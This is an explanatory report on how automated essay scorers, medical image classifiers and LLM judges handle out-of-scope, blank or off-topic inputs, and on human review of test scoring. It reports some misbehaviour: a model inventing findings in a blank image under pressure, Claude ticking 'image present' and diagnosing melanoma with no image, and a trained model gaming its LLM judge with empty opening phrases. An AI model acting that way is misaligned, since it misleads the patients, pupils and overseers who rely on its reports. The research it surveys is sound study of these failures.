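Raising the threshold up to 0.8 removes errors faster than right answers. Raising it further removes only right answers, because the one remaining error is the out-of-scope case that the classifier scored with high confidence. The operator would have to refuse nine cases out of ten to remove that error. A threshold helps with errors the scorer is unsure about, so the value of this approach depends on how many out-of-scope inputs look like case 2.

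### Lymphoma slides from other hospitals

An early medical test of dropout had mixed results. In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) used slides of 378 lymph nodes, of which 197 had follicular lymphoma, a cancer, and 181 had follicular hyperplasia, a benign condition that can look very similar under a microscope. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random lymphoma slide above a random benign one, was between 0.92 and 0.99 depending on image resolution.

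On familiar slides, the variance between repeated runs helped predict errors. At two of the resolutions, the network found every lymphoma with about 2% false alarms after refusing the most uncertain 10% of slides. Giving each diagnosis its own threshold also helped, because the network was generally more certain about lymphoma than about the benign condition. With separate thresholds, it made no errors after refusing 23% of cases, compared with 36% for a single threshold.

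The researchers then trained networks only on slides from their own centre. Their AUC was a perfect 1.0 on further slides from that centre, but between 0.63 and 0.69 on slides from elsewhere, where laboratories stain the tissue differently. A variance threshold of 0.03 excluded more than half of the outside cases and at most a tenth of the in-house ones.

That would have warned the operator that something was wrong with the outside slides as a group, but it did not make the remaining diagnoses safe. Syrykh and colleagues report an accuracy of 63% to 69% on the outside slides that passed the threshold, no better than on all the outside slides. If a hospital sent in 100 slides and the system refused 50, it would misdiagnose about 17 of the other 50 without a warning.

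These slides were in scope for a tool that any hospital may use, because they showed the right two conditions and differed only in having gone through another laboratory. The researchers also tried slides of other diseases, which were out of scope. The network still labelled each one as lymphoma or hyperplasia, though usually with more variance than on familiar slides. The researchers see the threshold as a temporary measure that can collect difficult slides for the next round of training, and found that training on slides from several centres dealt with the underlying problem.

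### Which signals work on medical images

Five years later, Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on the three medical classifiers in OpenMIBOOD. One classifier recognises dividing cells in tumour tissue, another identifies the instrument in a frame from gallbladder surgery, and the third checks brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. The table gives results for some of the detectors on near inputs, such as other tumour types, instruments from other operations and brains with a stroke. As before, random guessing would score 50%.

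| Signal | Tumour cells | Surgical instruments | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, using many layers of the network | 92% | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Distance from typical features, combined with energy (ViM) | 63% | 81% | 98% | 81% |
| Distance, using the last features only | 63% | 76% | 96% | 79% |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 62% | 55% | 98% | 72% |
| Highest class probability | 56% | 50% | 54% | 53% |
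| Repeated runs with dropout | 56% | 50% | 53% | 53% |
| Energy | 57% | 40% | 49% | 49% |

Signals that use the classifier's answer did little better than a coin toss. On surgical instruments, energy did worse than that, because it rated the foreign images as more familiar than the valid ones. The grasper, a gripping tool, shows how this can happen. The classifier's average probability was 79% when it labelled a valid image as a grasper, but 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. These instruments lay close to the graspers in the classifier's internal features, apparently because it used that class for instruments that didn't fit any other.

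The distance methods did much better on average, though mainly because of the brain scans. On tumour cells, three of the four scored below 65%. Far inputs were not always easier either. With the surgical classifier, distance in the last features scored 76% on other instruments but only 51% on images from different fields (eye surgery and bowel polyps).

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that even the winning detector's 96% may be misleading. Its developer has to tune it on examples of foreign inputs, and it uses early layers of the network, which respond to edges and colours. It is therefore very good at noticing a different scanner or stain. It did much worse on a tumour type that came from the same scanner and institution as the training data. It also separated valid tumour images taken with other scanners from the training images almost perfectly, at 99%, so it is likely to reject valid images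 if the scope covers any scanner.

On everyday photographs the ranking largely reverses, and signals that use the classifier's answer do better than distance. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may keep the features of valid images closer together. ViM did best across both, with 81% on the medical images and 72% on the photographs. But when set to accept 95% of valid medical images, it still accepted about half of the near out-of-scope ones.

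### Language models told when to abstain

The prompt for a language model that grades essays can state a confidence threshold, for example "give a mark only if you are at least 90% sure". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow such instructions. The prompts used a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* on average, so a model should answer only when *p* exceeds *t*. This is Chow's rule with a refusal cost of 1 − *t*.

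Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training, on short factual questions. With the threshold *t* at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line to the prompt telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

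Some decisions were inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, but one version made reversals like this on up to 40% of the questions. Telling the models how likely their answer was to be right barely helped. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. The model had to answer every question, then judge in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to adjust the probability the model gave to "correct" and make it more accurate. Ordinary code then compared the adjusted probability with *t*.

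| Threshold | With the "I abstain" line: answered | Of those, right | With the outside threshold: answered | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold responds to *t* by construction, and at 0.5 it clearly scored more points than the other method. At the stricter settings, the two methods scored about the same. The outside threshold also depended on having known answers to similar questions. When Moon made the conversion with one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set on more obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of the new questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored less than it would have by always abstaining.

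Training a model to follow the rule was no more reliable. One model, trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but that rose to more than 93% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words".

The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems. Moon reports that four frontier models in the study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they would still have scored better by abstaining every time. The questions also all had answers, so they tested caution about errors, not recognition of foreign inputs. Offering an essay scorer a "not scored" option can make a large difference, but a high refusal rate doesn't show that the model is applying the stated threshold. To check that,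 the operator has to change the threshold and see whether the refusals change with it.

### Do these signals measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues, whose network could barely distinguish dogs from its familiar pictures, argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of signal. The operator wants to know whether an input is in scope. The highest class probability measures whether the model is unsure which class to choose, and distance measures whether the input's features are unusual. Neither reliably answers the operator's question, because an in-scope input can be ambiguous or unusual and an out-of-scope input can be neither.

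Some ordinary ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, so a good classifier should be uncertain about them. Signals based on the classifier's answer separated these valid pictures from foreign ones, which belong to no ImageNet class, with a score of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Foreign pictures of striped textures produced the same level of uncertainty as valid pictures. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of valid pictures also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones on average.

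To test how much a better formula could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both valid and foreign pictures, though a real detector would never have both. Its error was still more than 5% with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, because some foreign pictures had the same features as valid ones. Using only the most informative features improved the distance method by more than ten points on average. But the features that helped it detect one foreign collection made it worse at detecting others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance. Balachandran traced one detector's poor score to a mislabelled test set but measured a similar gap on other data, so correcting the labels removes only part of the problem.

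The usual remedies have drawbacks. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of foreign pictures helped it detect many others, but cut its accuracy on valid pictures with noise or other changes by more than ten points. Adding a "none of these" class worked only for inputs similar to that class's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It rejected bottles and cans but did not reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Using disagreement between models to detect foreign inputs can work less well as the amount of valid training data grows, because the models come to agree about everything, including foreign inputs. In a test with three classes, the additional data made detection worse.

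Another idea is to model the training data directly and reject improbable inputs. Suppose valid inputs cluster symmetrically around 0 on some scale and foreign ones cluster around 2. A perfect model of the valid inputs assigns equal probability to 2 and −2, although only values near 2 suggest a foreign source. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of the foreign inputs, which this approach was meant to avoid.

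Defenders of uncertainty signals reply that the aim is to filter out whatever the model cannot handle properly, not to recognise where an input came from. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes the purpose this way. On this view, a system that hands an ambiguous but valid photograph to a person has worked correctly, and a test that counts this as a failure is flawed. Guérin and colleagues, who want monitors to catch the model's errors, simulated a detector that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly. In most of their tests with new classes, it still missed more than 7% of the errors, because the model also got familiar inputs wrong. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes measuring how well a system detects unfamiliar inputs together with how well it detects its errors on familiar ones.

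The reply is convincing for ambiguous inputs. If two diagnoses are equally plausible, somebody should look at the scan, and few operators will mind that the system didn't first check whether the scan was out of scope. The reply is much weaker for striped textures or the pig-kidney instruments. A classifier can't be right about an input that belongs to none of its classes, so a confident answer there is an error by the defenders' own standard, and the uncertainty signal failed to flag it.

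Some signals are also more likely than others to confuse difficult valid inputs with foreign ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 models and found that those using the top probability were at risk of this mistake. Detectors that used richer features, such as NNGuide, had little of this risk. Yet NNGuide averaged only 52% on near inputs in OpenMIBOOD, so a detector that avoids this confusion may still miss foreign medical images.

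Whatever disturbs the model may also disturb its signal. Dario and colleagues added noise to the images given to their runway-finding model. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images, but a monitor that used its internal features rejected only 13%. A much simpler monitor, which compared properties such as brightness and the number of edges with the training images, rejected every image. But it was far too strict, because it also rejected nearly every image with the lightest noise, when the model still found the runway correctly in 68% of images.

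It is also hard to predict how well any of these signals will catch unforeseen inputs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* points out that developers can measure how often a detector rejects valid inputs, because they have a representative sample of those. It argues that no such sample exists for out-of-scope inputs, so a detection rate measured on one set of them can't be generalized to the rest.

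The exam board could sensibly send examiners the essays the scorer is least certain about. Some will be valid but odd, and these will take only a few minutes to read. The essays sent may well include a page of chess moves, but probably not a fluent essay on school uniforms.

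## The case for relying on a more capable scorer

Optimists expect out-of-scope inputs to become less of a problem as scorers improve. They argue that older scorers failed because they counted surface features such as length and rare words, which is how the Babel essays earned 4s and 5s. A measure of uncertainty can miss an essay on school uniforms submitted for a question about banning cars, because nothing in the essay's language is unusual. But anyone who reads the essay alongside the question will immediately see the mismatch. A scorer built on a modern language model can make the same comparison, so it should mark irrelevant material down on its own.

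A filter that decides whether an essay addresses the question has to read the essay about as well as the scorer does, so the operator might as well let the scorer do both jobs. Like a measure of uncertainty, a capable scorer also needs no list of bad inputs. If the question asks for an argument about cars, the scorer can reject both a recipe and a page of chess moves because neither contains one.

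A low mark is still a score, and it is safe only if the person who gets it can see it and have it corrected. A capable scorer therefore has to do more than notice that something is wrong.

### Answers moved to the wrong question

The best evidence for relying on a more capable scorer comes from *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, in which Cole Walsh and Rodica Ivan examined the scorer for a test of students' personal and professional judgement. In one of the test's 30 questions, two friends leading a group project clash over a strict schedule, and the student must explain how they could have planned the work better with their group. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series check each answer for features of a good response, such as a way of managing the disagreement, and a regression formula turns those features into a score from 1 to 5. The developers built the system with 26,571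 answers marked by trained people, and it performed about as well as those people.

Walsh and Ivan re-scored 545 answers, which averaged 3.11 when paired with their own questions. Pairing each answer with a question about a different skill lowered the average to 1.69 and raised the share with the lowest possible mark from 3.7% to 35.0%. With another question about the same skill, the average was 2.38 and 13.2% got the lowest mark.

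These penalties are heavy enough that a student would gain nothing by handing in an answer to the wrong question. But most of the misplaced answers still received an ordinary-looking score. Among those that scored above the lowest mark, answers moved to a different skill averaged about 2.1 out of 5, and those moved within the same skill averaged about 2.6, which a teacher will take to mean a mediocre answer.

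The penalty is milder when the answer comes from another question on the same skill because the system looks for the same features in every question about collaboration, for example, although it may weight them differently. An answer that proposes a group meeting shows collaboration whichever of those questions the student was answering. The low marks therefore seem to come from missing features, and the scorer could have given them without detecting that the answer belonged to another question.

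### Padding, repetition and damaged spelling

Walsh and Ivan also altered the answers while leaving them under the right questions.

| Change to the answer | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| The whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| A sentence added that names the skill under test | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 |
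| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 |
| 50% of characters altered | 1.70 |

The result for repetition reverses an older one. Walsh and Ivan cite a study in which repetition raised an earlier neural scorer's scores by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. The newer scorer clearly doesn't reward length or long words. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer without raising their scores, and when a language model rewrote the answers from about a tenth-grade reading level to below a fifth-grade one, the average fell only to 3.00.

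The same figures are less comforting for the exam board. Its rules call for withholding the mark from an essay that is mostly repeated text, but a drop of 0.29 would not alert anyone to such an essay. Even with half the characters altered, the average score stayed well above the minimum.

The tolerance for spelling errors is deliberate, because the test measures judgement and a hurried student shouldn't lose marks for bad typing. It also shows how good these models are at filling gaps. Walsh and Ivan give a sample sentence with 30% damage, in which "results indicate" has become "esflts indicape", and the scorer can handle text that damaged. This ability is useful for recovering a worthwhile answer, but could be a liability when the student wrote nothing.

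The study covers one scorer on one test, and schools use the test mainly for feedback. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test. Even so, they recommend building systems that flag unusual answers, because their scorer didn't give every off-topic answer the lowest mark. A flag would let the operator assign a set score to such answers or explain them to whoever uses the results.

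### Answers with nothing in them

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested how a model grades answers that have no content. They gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, short science questions with reference answers and asked it to label each student's answer as correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or "non domain". They then replaced the students' answers with fixed text, such as an admission of ignorance, praise for the answer's own quality or an instruction to give full marks. The model rejected more than 90% of the replacements of each type, although nobody had trained it to do so.

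The model gave credit to one generic word, submitted in place of an answer, 9.6% of the time. In one case, it praised the student for correctly explaining why two solutions would have the same mass, although the submission contained no explanation. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model had reconstructed one from the question and the reference answer. The model also frequently labelled genuine but irrelevant answers as partially correct. This is a bigger worry for a school, because pupils are more likely to write something irrelevant than to submit a single word.

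Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found far higher failure rates, including for the same model. They discovered the flaw by accident while training a model to solve problems, with a language model as the judge. The trainee stopped solving anything and produced only brief opening phrases, which the judge had been accepting as correct answers. The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers on five sets of questions. Some were blank or a single punctuation mark, and others introduced an answer without giving one. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the response, and had to reply yes or no.

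| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, on average | Highest rate for any one answer and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (70B) | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
| o1 | 6% | 37% |

GPT-4o accepted blank or punctuation-only answers up to about 35% of the time. The two large open models accepted a single stock phrase as an answer 60% to 90% of the time.

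Skill at ordinary grading does not explain this ranking. On ordinary answers, the larger Qwen model agreed with human graders more closely than the smaller one did (0.88 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it accepted about five times as many near-empty answers. An operator who compared the two only on real students' work would have chosen the one that was worse at rejecting near-empty answers. Across seven sizes of Qwen model, those in the middle best combined good grading with few false acceptances. The smallest accepted even fewer empty answers, but it could hardly grade.

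Qwen2.5-72B wrongly gave credit to a one-word answer only 9.6% of the time in Deng and colleagues' study, but it accepted the same answer 69% to 91% of the time, depending on the questions, in Zhao and colleagues' study. The labels probably account for some of the difference, since Deng and colleagues offered "irrelevant" and "non domain" while Zhao and colleagues offered only yes and no. But the questions also differed, and Deng and colleagues asked for a short justification after each label. An easy experiment would be to change only the labels, which would show how much they matter.

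Running the same judge several times doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues told the judges to reason step by step and took a majority vote of five verdicts. The larger Qwen model's average fell from 67% to 51%, but the smaller one's rose from 13% to 40%. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each real answer and kept only the grades on which the runs largely agreed. With the five labels, requiring more agreement raised accuracy from 59% to 64% but reduced the share of grades they kept from 93% to 54%.

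Hiding the question from the judge worked better on school arithmetic than on general reasoning. On arithmetic, the larger Qwen model's rate fell from 88% to zero, presumably because it could then only compare the response with the reference answer. On general reasoning, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and a judge often needs the question to grade such answers fairly.

Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the failure through training, without needing a bigger model, but they had to know about the problem first. They added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. None of the added sentences matched the ten test answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of near-empty answers on average, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90.

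Nobody appears to have published a retest of these answers on the leading models of late 2026, so the rates in the table describe an earlier generation of judges. Newer judges may have lost some of the weakness. Operators can check this themselves if they include blank answers as a separate group. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two identical answers was better. Llama-3.1-8B correctly declared a tie for all 40 pairs that contained text, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs that were empty or contained only spaces. A test on ordinary text alone would have missed this failure. Those 80 trials repeated just two prompts, so they show that the failure exists but give little evidence of how common it is.

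### Missing, blank and mismatched images

A missing image ought to be easier to notice than an off-topic essay. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models yes-or-no questions about medical images, then repeated the questions with no image, with a black image and with a random image from the same collection.

| Image supplied | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
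|---|---|---|
| The right one | 76% | 0.87 |
| None | 54% | 0.79 |
| Black | 54% | 0.79 |
| Another medical image | 56% | 0.90 |

Confidence here is the probability the model gave its preferred answer, so it can't fall below 0.5. Without the right image, the models did little better than chance, but their confidence fell only slightly, and it rose when the image was mismatched.

Part of that rise may be legitimate. The models answered "no" to 71% of the questions when the image was mismatched, compared with 51% when it was correct, and "no" may often have been true of the mismatched image. A model given an image of a knee and asked whether the lungs show pneumonia can reasonably answer "no" with high confidence. That answer is still dangerous, because the hospital will record it for a patient whose lungs nobody has examined.

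These models were small, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, and could choose between only two answers. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test that includes questions a video cannot settle, suggests that having few answers to choose from discourages models from abstaining, because a guess seems to carry little penalty. It also found that models notice an impossible question more readily than a picture that lacks the necessary information. The format that Wu and colleagues used therefore makes abstaining hard, although many working scorers share it.

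Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, tested a leading commercial model on 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors. They replaced each image with a white rectangle of the same size and told the model that it could abstain if the image was missing or unreadable. The model noted the blank image on 35 questions, but it confidently answered 29 of those and abstained on only six. In a second run with the same questions, it abstained on four.

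The model had some reason to answer despite the blank image. In earlier runs, it had consistently answered 38 of the questions correctly with or without the image, and this time it got 37 of them right with the blank. An exam candidate would be sensible to do the same. But if a hospital uses a model to read images, a correct guess from the patient's notes hides the failed upload, and the next guess may be wrong.

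In one case involving a heart trace, the model reported that the image was empty, listed the features it could not assess, and said that in a real examination it would ask for the image to be displayed properly. It then chose answer C. When the researchers asked whether it was sure, it described an irregular heart rhythm in the white rectangle. By the end of ten rounds of such challenges, the model had abandoned all of its abstentions.

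In Avelar's tests on lung scans, by contrast, a neutral request to confirm never reversed a correct refusal. This may be because Avelar asked the models whether the scans were fit to compare, so spotting a defect was the task, whereas Felizzi and colleagues' model had to choose an answer and the blank image was an obstacle to doing so. This comparison is tentative because there were only four to six abstentions per run.

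In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) found that a model could recognise that an image was missing and ignore this within a single reply. Vohra asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose patients from an image. The prompt stated that an image was attached, but there was none. In most trials, it also gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models had to fill in a form with one field for the diagnosis, which they could leave null, and another for their reasoning.

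Claude left the diagnosis null for most of the patients described. But for a 65-year-old white man who asked about a "skin mole", it entered melanoma in 94 of 100 replies, and in 62 of those it acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing. Software that read only the diagnosis field would have recorded 94 suspected cancers, while an auditor who read only the reasoning would have counted 62 of those replies as refusals. The form also had a box for whether an image was present, and Claude ticked it all 100 times. The false statement in the prompt may have caused that, but hospital software can generate the same statement when a file fails to load.

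Changing "mole" to "lesion" made Claude refuse every time. GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis in some of its replies about every kind of patient tested. Gemini left the diagnosis field null in at least 97 of 100 replies about each kind of patient. A capable model can therefore withhold a diagnosis reliably under these conditions, but an operator could not have assumed that all three would.

Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures from questions about them and found that the latest version of a model sometimes described the missing picture more often than its predecessors did. They also showed that a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model uses the image. They trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images, and it outscored both the leading image models and radiologists on new questions from the same collection.

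### Noticing a problem and withholding a score

These results make sense if noticing a bad input and withholding a score are separate abilities. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured each separately in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They gave two models questions that lacked necessary information, including mathematics problems and medical cases. Another model then checked whether the tested models mentioned the gap in their written reasoning and whether they declined to answer in their final response.

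| Version | DeepSeek-R1-Distill (14B): noticed | Withheld | Qwen3-Thinking (30B): noticed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 19% | 53% | 21% |
| Told to check for missing information first | 57% | 53% | 73% | 66% |
| Trained to judge answerability first | 89% | 89% | 73% | 72% |

The original models acted on only about 40% of the gaps they noticed. Prompting them to check the question first helped a great deal. For the third version, the researchers trained the models to state in writing whether the question had an answer before trying to solve it, and to stop if it didn't. These models withheld an answer in more than 99% of cases where they noticed a gap.

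The difference between detecting a defect and acting on it is clearest in the Qwen model. Training made it act on nearly every defect it detected, but it detected no more than it had with the prompt, so it still answered more than a quarter of the defective questions. Training also reduced how often the models answered questions that had all the necessary information, from 100% to 92% for DeepSeek and to 95% for Qwen.

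A similar pattern appears in AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other had a single defect that should have made the agent decline or ask for clarification. On average, the models carried out 81% of the sound tasks and correctly held back on 59% of the defective ones. A model that completed the sound task in a pair was no more likely to hold back on the defective one, and the average correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). Later GPT-5 models were better at acting but worse at holding back than earlier ones, while Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back. When the defect became apparent only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the information that should have stopped it.

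A scorer has a simpler job than an agent, so those percentages don't apply to scorers. But they are evidence against the hope that general progress will solve the problem of out-of-scope inputs. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) likewise reports that the rate at which models committed to an answer on unknowable questions ranged from 0 to 100%, with no consistent relation to capability.

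Optimists are right that better models read the input better. The GPT-5 scorer penalised misplaced answers and repeated text, which alone prevents much of the harm that older scorers could do. But optimists are wrong to assume that a scorer will refuse to score an input it recognises as bad. Whether it withholds a score depends heavily on what the operator asks for and whether the form allows it.

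An operator can use a capable model to read an input without trusting it to act on what it notices. The exam board could first ask the model, without mentioning a mark, to state what an essay argues and whether it addresses the question about cars. Ordinary code would then request a mark if the model answered yes and record "not scored" otherwise. This is in effect a separate scope check that uses the same model. Code should also check whatever it can directly, such as whether the file contains any text, because Claude's ticked boxes show how unreliable a model's own report may be. The board would still need to test the arrangement on valid essays, because Gu, Li and colleagues trained models to check first, and those models rejected 5% to 8% of the questions they could have answered.

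## The case for human review

Filters, uncertainty thresholds and capable models all need someone to write the rules, set the threshold or word the question that the model answers first. Supporters of human review argue that only a person can reliably recognise a kind of input that nobody listed in advance. A recruiter who opened Schellmann's garbled transcript would see at once that something was wrong, and an examiner who found a chess game in a pile of essays would put it aside without needing a rule for it.

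Supporters of human review also argue that someone should be accountable for a score. A person who loses a job or a university place because of a score may want to know who decided it and why. An examiner can explain a mark, defend it before a panel and admit a mistake. A language model can also produce an explanation, but nobody can hold the model to account for it. This argument would still hold even if machines became better than people at spotting strange inputs.

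OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led study published in May 2026, argues firmly for human authority. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for real assessments at three British universities. Their combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% of those from Nottingham and 35% of those from Manchester Metropolitan. All three models tended to undermark the best essays and overmark the worst. They also favoured length and a wide vocabulary, which had almost no effect on the human marks. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a similar shift towards the middle when ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays, with a gap of 40 marks out of 100 in one case.

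The models agreed with one another more than with people, and at least two of the three chose the same degree class for over 99% of the essays. An operator who checks one model against another could therefore mistake a shared bias for confirmation.

OpRaise's advisory board concluded that final authority over marks must stay with people, however much a university uses AI. Staff and students in the study's focus groups took the same view, and some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. The study did not test whether people recognise out-of-scope inputs better than models do, because all 761 essays were genuine coursework or exam answers. The board's position also rests partly on what teachers and students owe each other, so more accurate models would not resolve the question.

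### Four ways to involve a person

"Human review" can mean four arrangements, which catch different inputs. Suppose 100,000 pupils sit the exam about banning cars, and 50 hand in fluent essays on another question. The scorer gives these essays ordinary marks, and neither the filters nor the uncertainty measure flags any of them.

| Arrangement | Out-of-scope inputs it can catch | Result for the 50 essays |
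|---|---|---|
| People review flagged cases | Those that a filter or the scorer already finds suspicious | Nobody reads them |
| People review a random 10% | Any kind, but only about one in ten of each | Someone reads about five |
| People read everything a second time | Any kind that an attentive reader would recognise | Someone reads all 50 |
| Those affected can appeal | Those whose score somebody sees and thinks too low | Someone reads the few whose writers complain |

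Having people review only flagged cases uses their time efficiently, but they don't see the cases that the flagging method misses. This kind of review therefore can't provide the main benefit that supporters claim for human review, which is recognising inputs that nobody foresaw.

A random 10% sample has about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of containing at least one of the 50 essays. Finding one may be enough to prompt a search for the rest, but without that search, about 45 pupils keep a mark for the wrong essay. If there were only five such essays in the whole exam, the sample would miss them all 59% of the time.

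A second reading of every answer gives the best protection and costs the most. New Jersey's school tests used to have one. According to GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, from about 2016 a person and a machine each scored every piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores differed widely. By 2025, the machine alone scored about 90% of essays. For the tests introduced in 2026, the contractor expected people to score about 25% of answers, including those the system flags as "unusual" or "borderline".

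### What Texas sends to a person

Texas uses flags, a random sample and appeals to select test answers for human review. Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that an automated engine first scores every answer on the English-language tests, and that at least a quarter then go to people, whose scores replace the engine's. The engine flags an answer for human scoring if its confidence is low or if it assigns a "condition code", a label for a problem such as too few words.

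However, the Texas Education Agency describes a narrower arrangement in a technical report on the spring 2024 reading tests, where six of the nine condition codes gave the pupil a zero without human review. The ESC Region 13 guide to the tests follows the public version. The table shows what happened to the 3.2 million essays. The shares in its last three rows cover only the flags from the engine's final version.

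| What the engine detected | Share of essays | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than nine words | 4.7% | Zero, no human reading |
| 80% or more copied from the exam material | 3.9% | Zero, no human reading |
| A refusal, such as "I don't know" | 1.1% | Zero, no human reading |
| Nothing typed | 0.2% | Zero, no human reading |
| Mostly Spanish | 0.1% | Zero, no human reading |
| Mostly repeated text | Under 0.1% | Zero, no human reading |
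| An unusual score, such as a high one for a very short essay | 0.9% | An expert scored it |
| Many words absent from the training essays | 0.2% | An expert scored it |
| Resemblance to answers that people had rejected | Under 0.1% | An expert scored it |

The first six rows add up to 10%, or about 320,000 zeros that no person checked. The state's rules prescribe those zeros, and most are probably fair, since there is little to mark in an eight-word essay. But a pupil whose keyboard failed after one sentence gets the same zero as a pupil who refused to write, and a person would review either essay only on appeal.

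The last row matters most for essays on the wrong question. Human scorers in Texas can label an answer as off-topic, indecipherable or not in prose, and the engine was supposed to learn from those labels. For many questions, it had too few labelled examples to do so. For those questions, a fluent off-topic essay would reach a person only if it was randomly sampled, appealed or scored with low confidence. Low confidence is a doubtful safeguard because the developers removed answers with these labels before training the engine.

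Where experts did read flagged essays, they corrected some mistakes. They gave a zero for ideas to 97% of the 1,868 third-grade essays flagged for unfamiliar words. The agency suggested that this flag might not need human review in future. But if the engine had automatically given all of these essays a zero, about 56 children would have lost marks they had earned.

About 16% of all answers went to human scorers because the engine had low confidence in its scores. On the short answers in this group, the engine matched the human score 72.5% of the time, compared with 87.1% in the random sample, so the low-confidence flag does find answers that the engine scores poorly. People also found these short answers harder to score, with two human scorers agreeing on 78.9% of them, compared with 84.8% in the random sample.

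The random sample, roughly a tenth of all answers, could also show how often the engine gives ordinary scores to out-of-scope essays. The agency would only have to look up the engine's scores for the essays that people labelled off-topic or indecipherable. Instead, it excluded those essays before calculating agreement, so the published agreement figures describe only valid essays. Its counts suggest that it excluded about 3,700 of the 291,526 sampled essays, though some of these may have the engine's own codes.

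### Why rescoring figures are not error rates

Texas schools can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Requests for open-ended reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, of which the engine had given 58% and people had given 42%.

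The figures Menchaca reports do not show whether the engine or people make proportionally more mistakes, because they do not include how many of the requests concerned each kind of scorer. The engine accounts for about 7,700 of the raised scores (58%) and people for about 5,600 (42%). The 58% could suggest a problem with the engine, but people score only about a quarter of answers, so the 42% could equally suggest that they make more than their share of mistakes. If 50,000 of the requests had concerned engine scores, reviewers would have raised 15% of those and 39% of the human ones. If only 30,000 had, reviewers would have raised 26% of the engine scores and 16% of the human ones.

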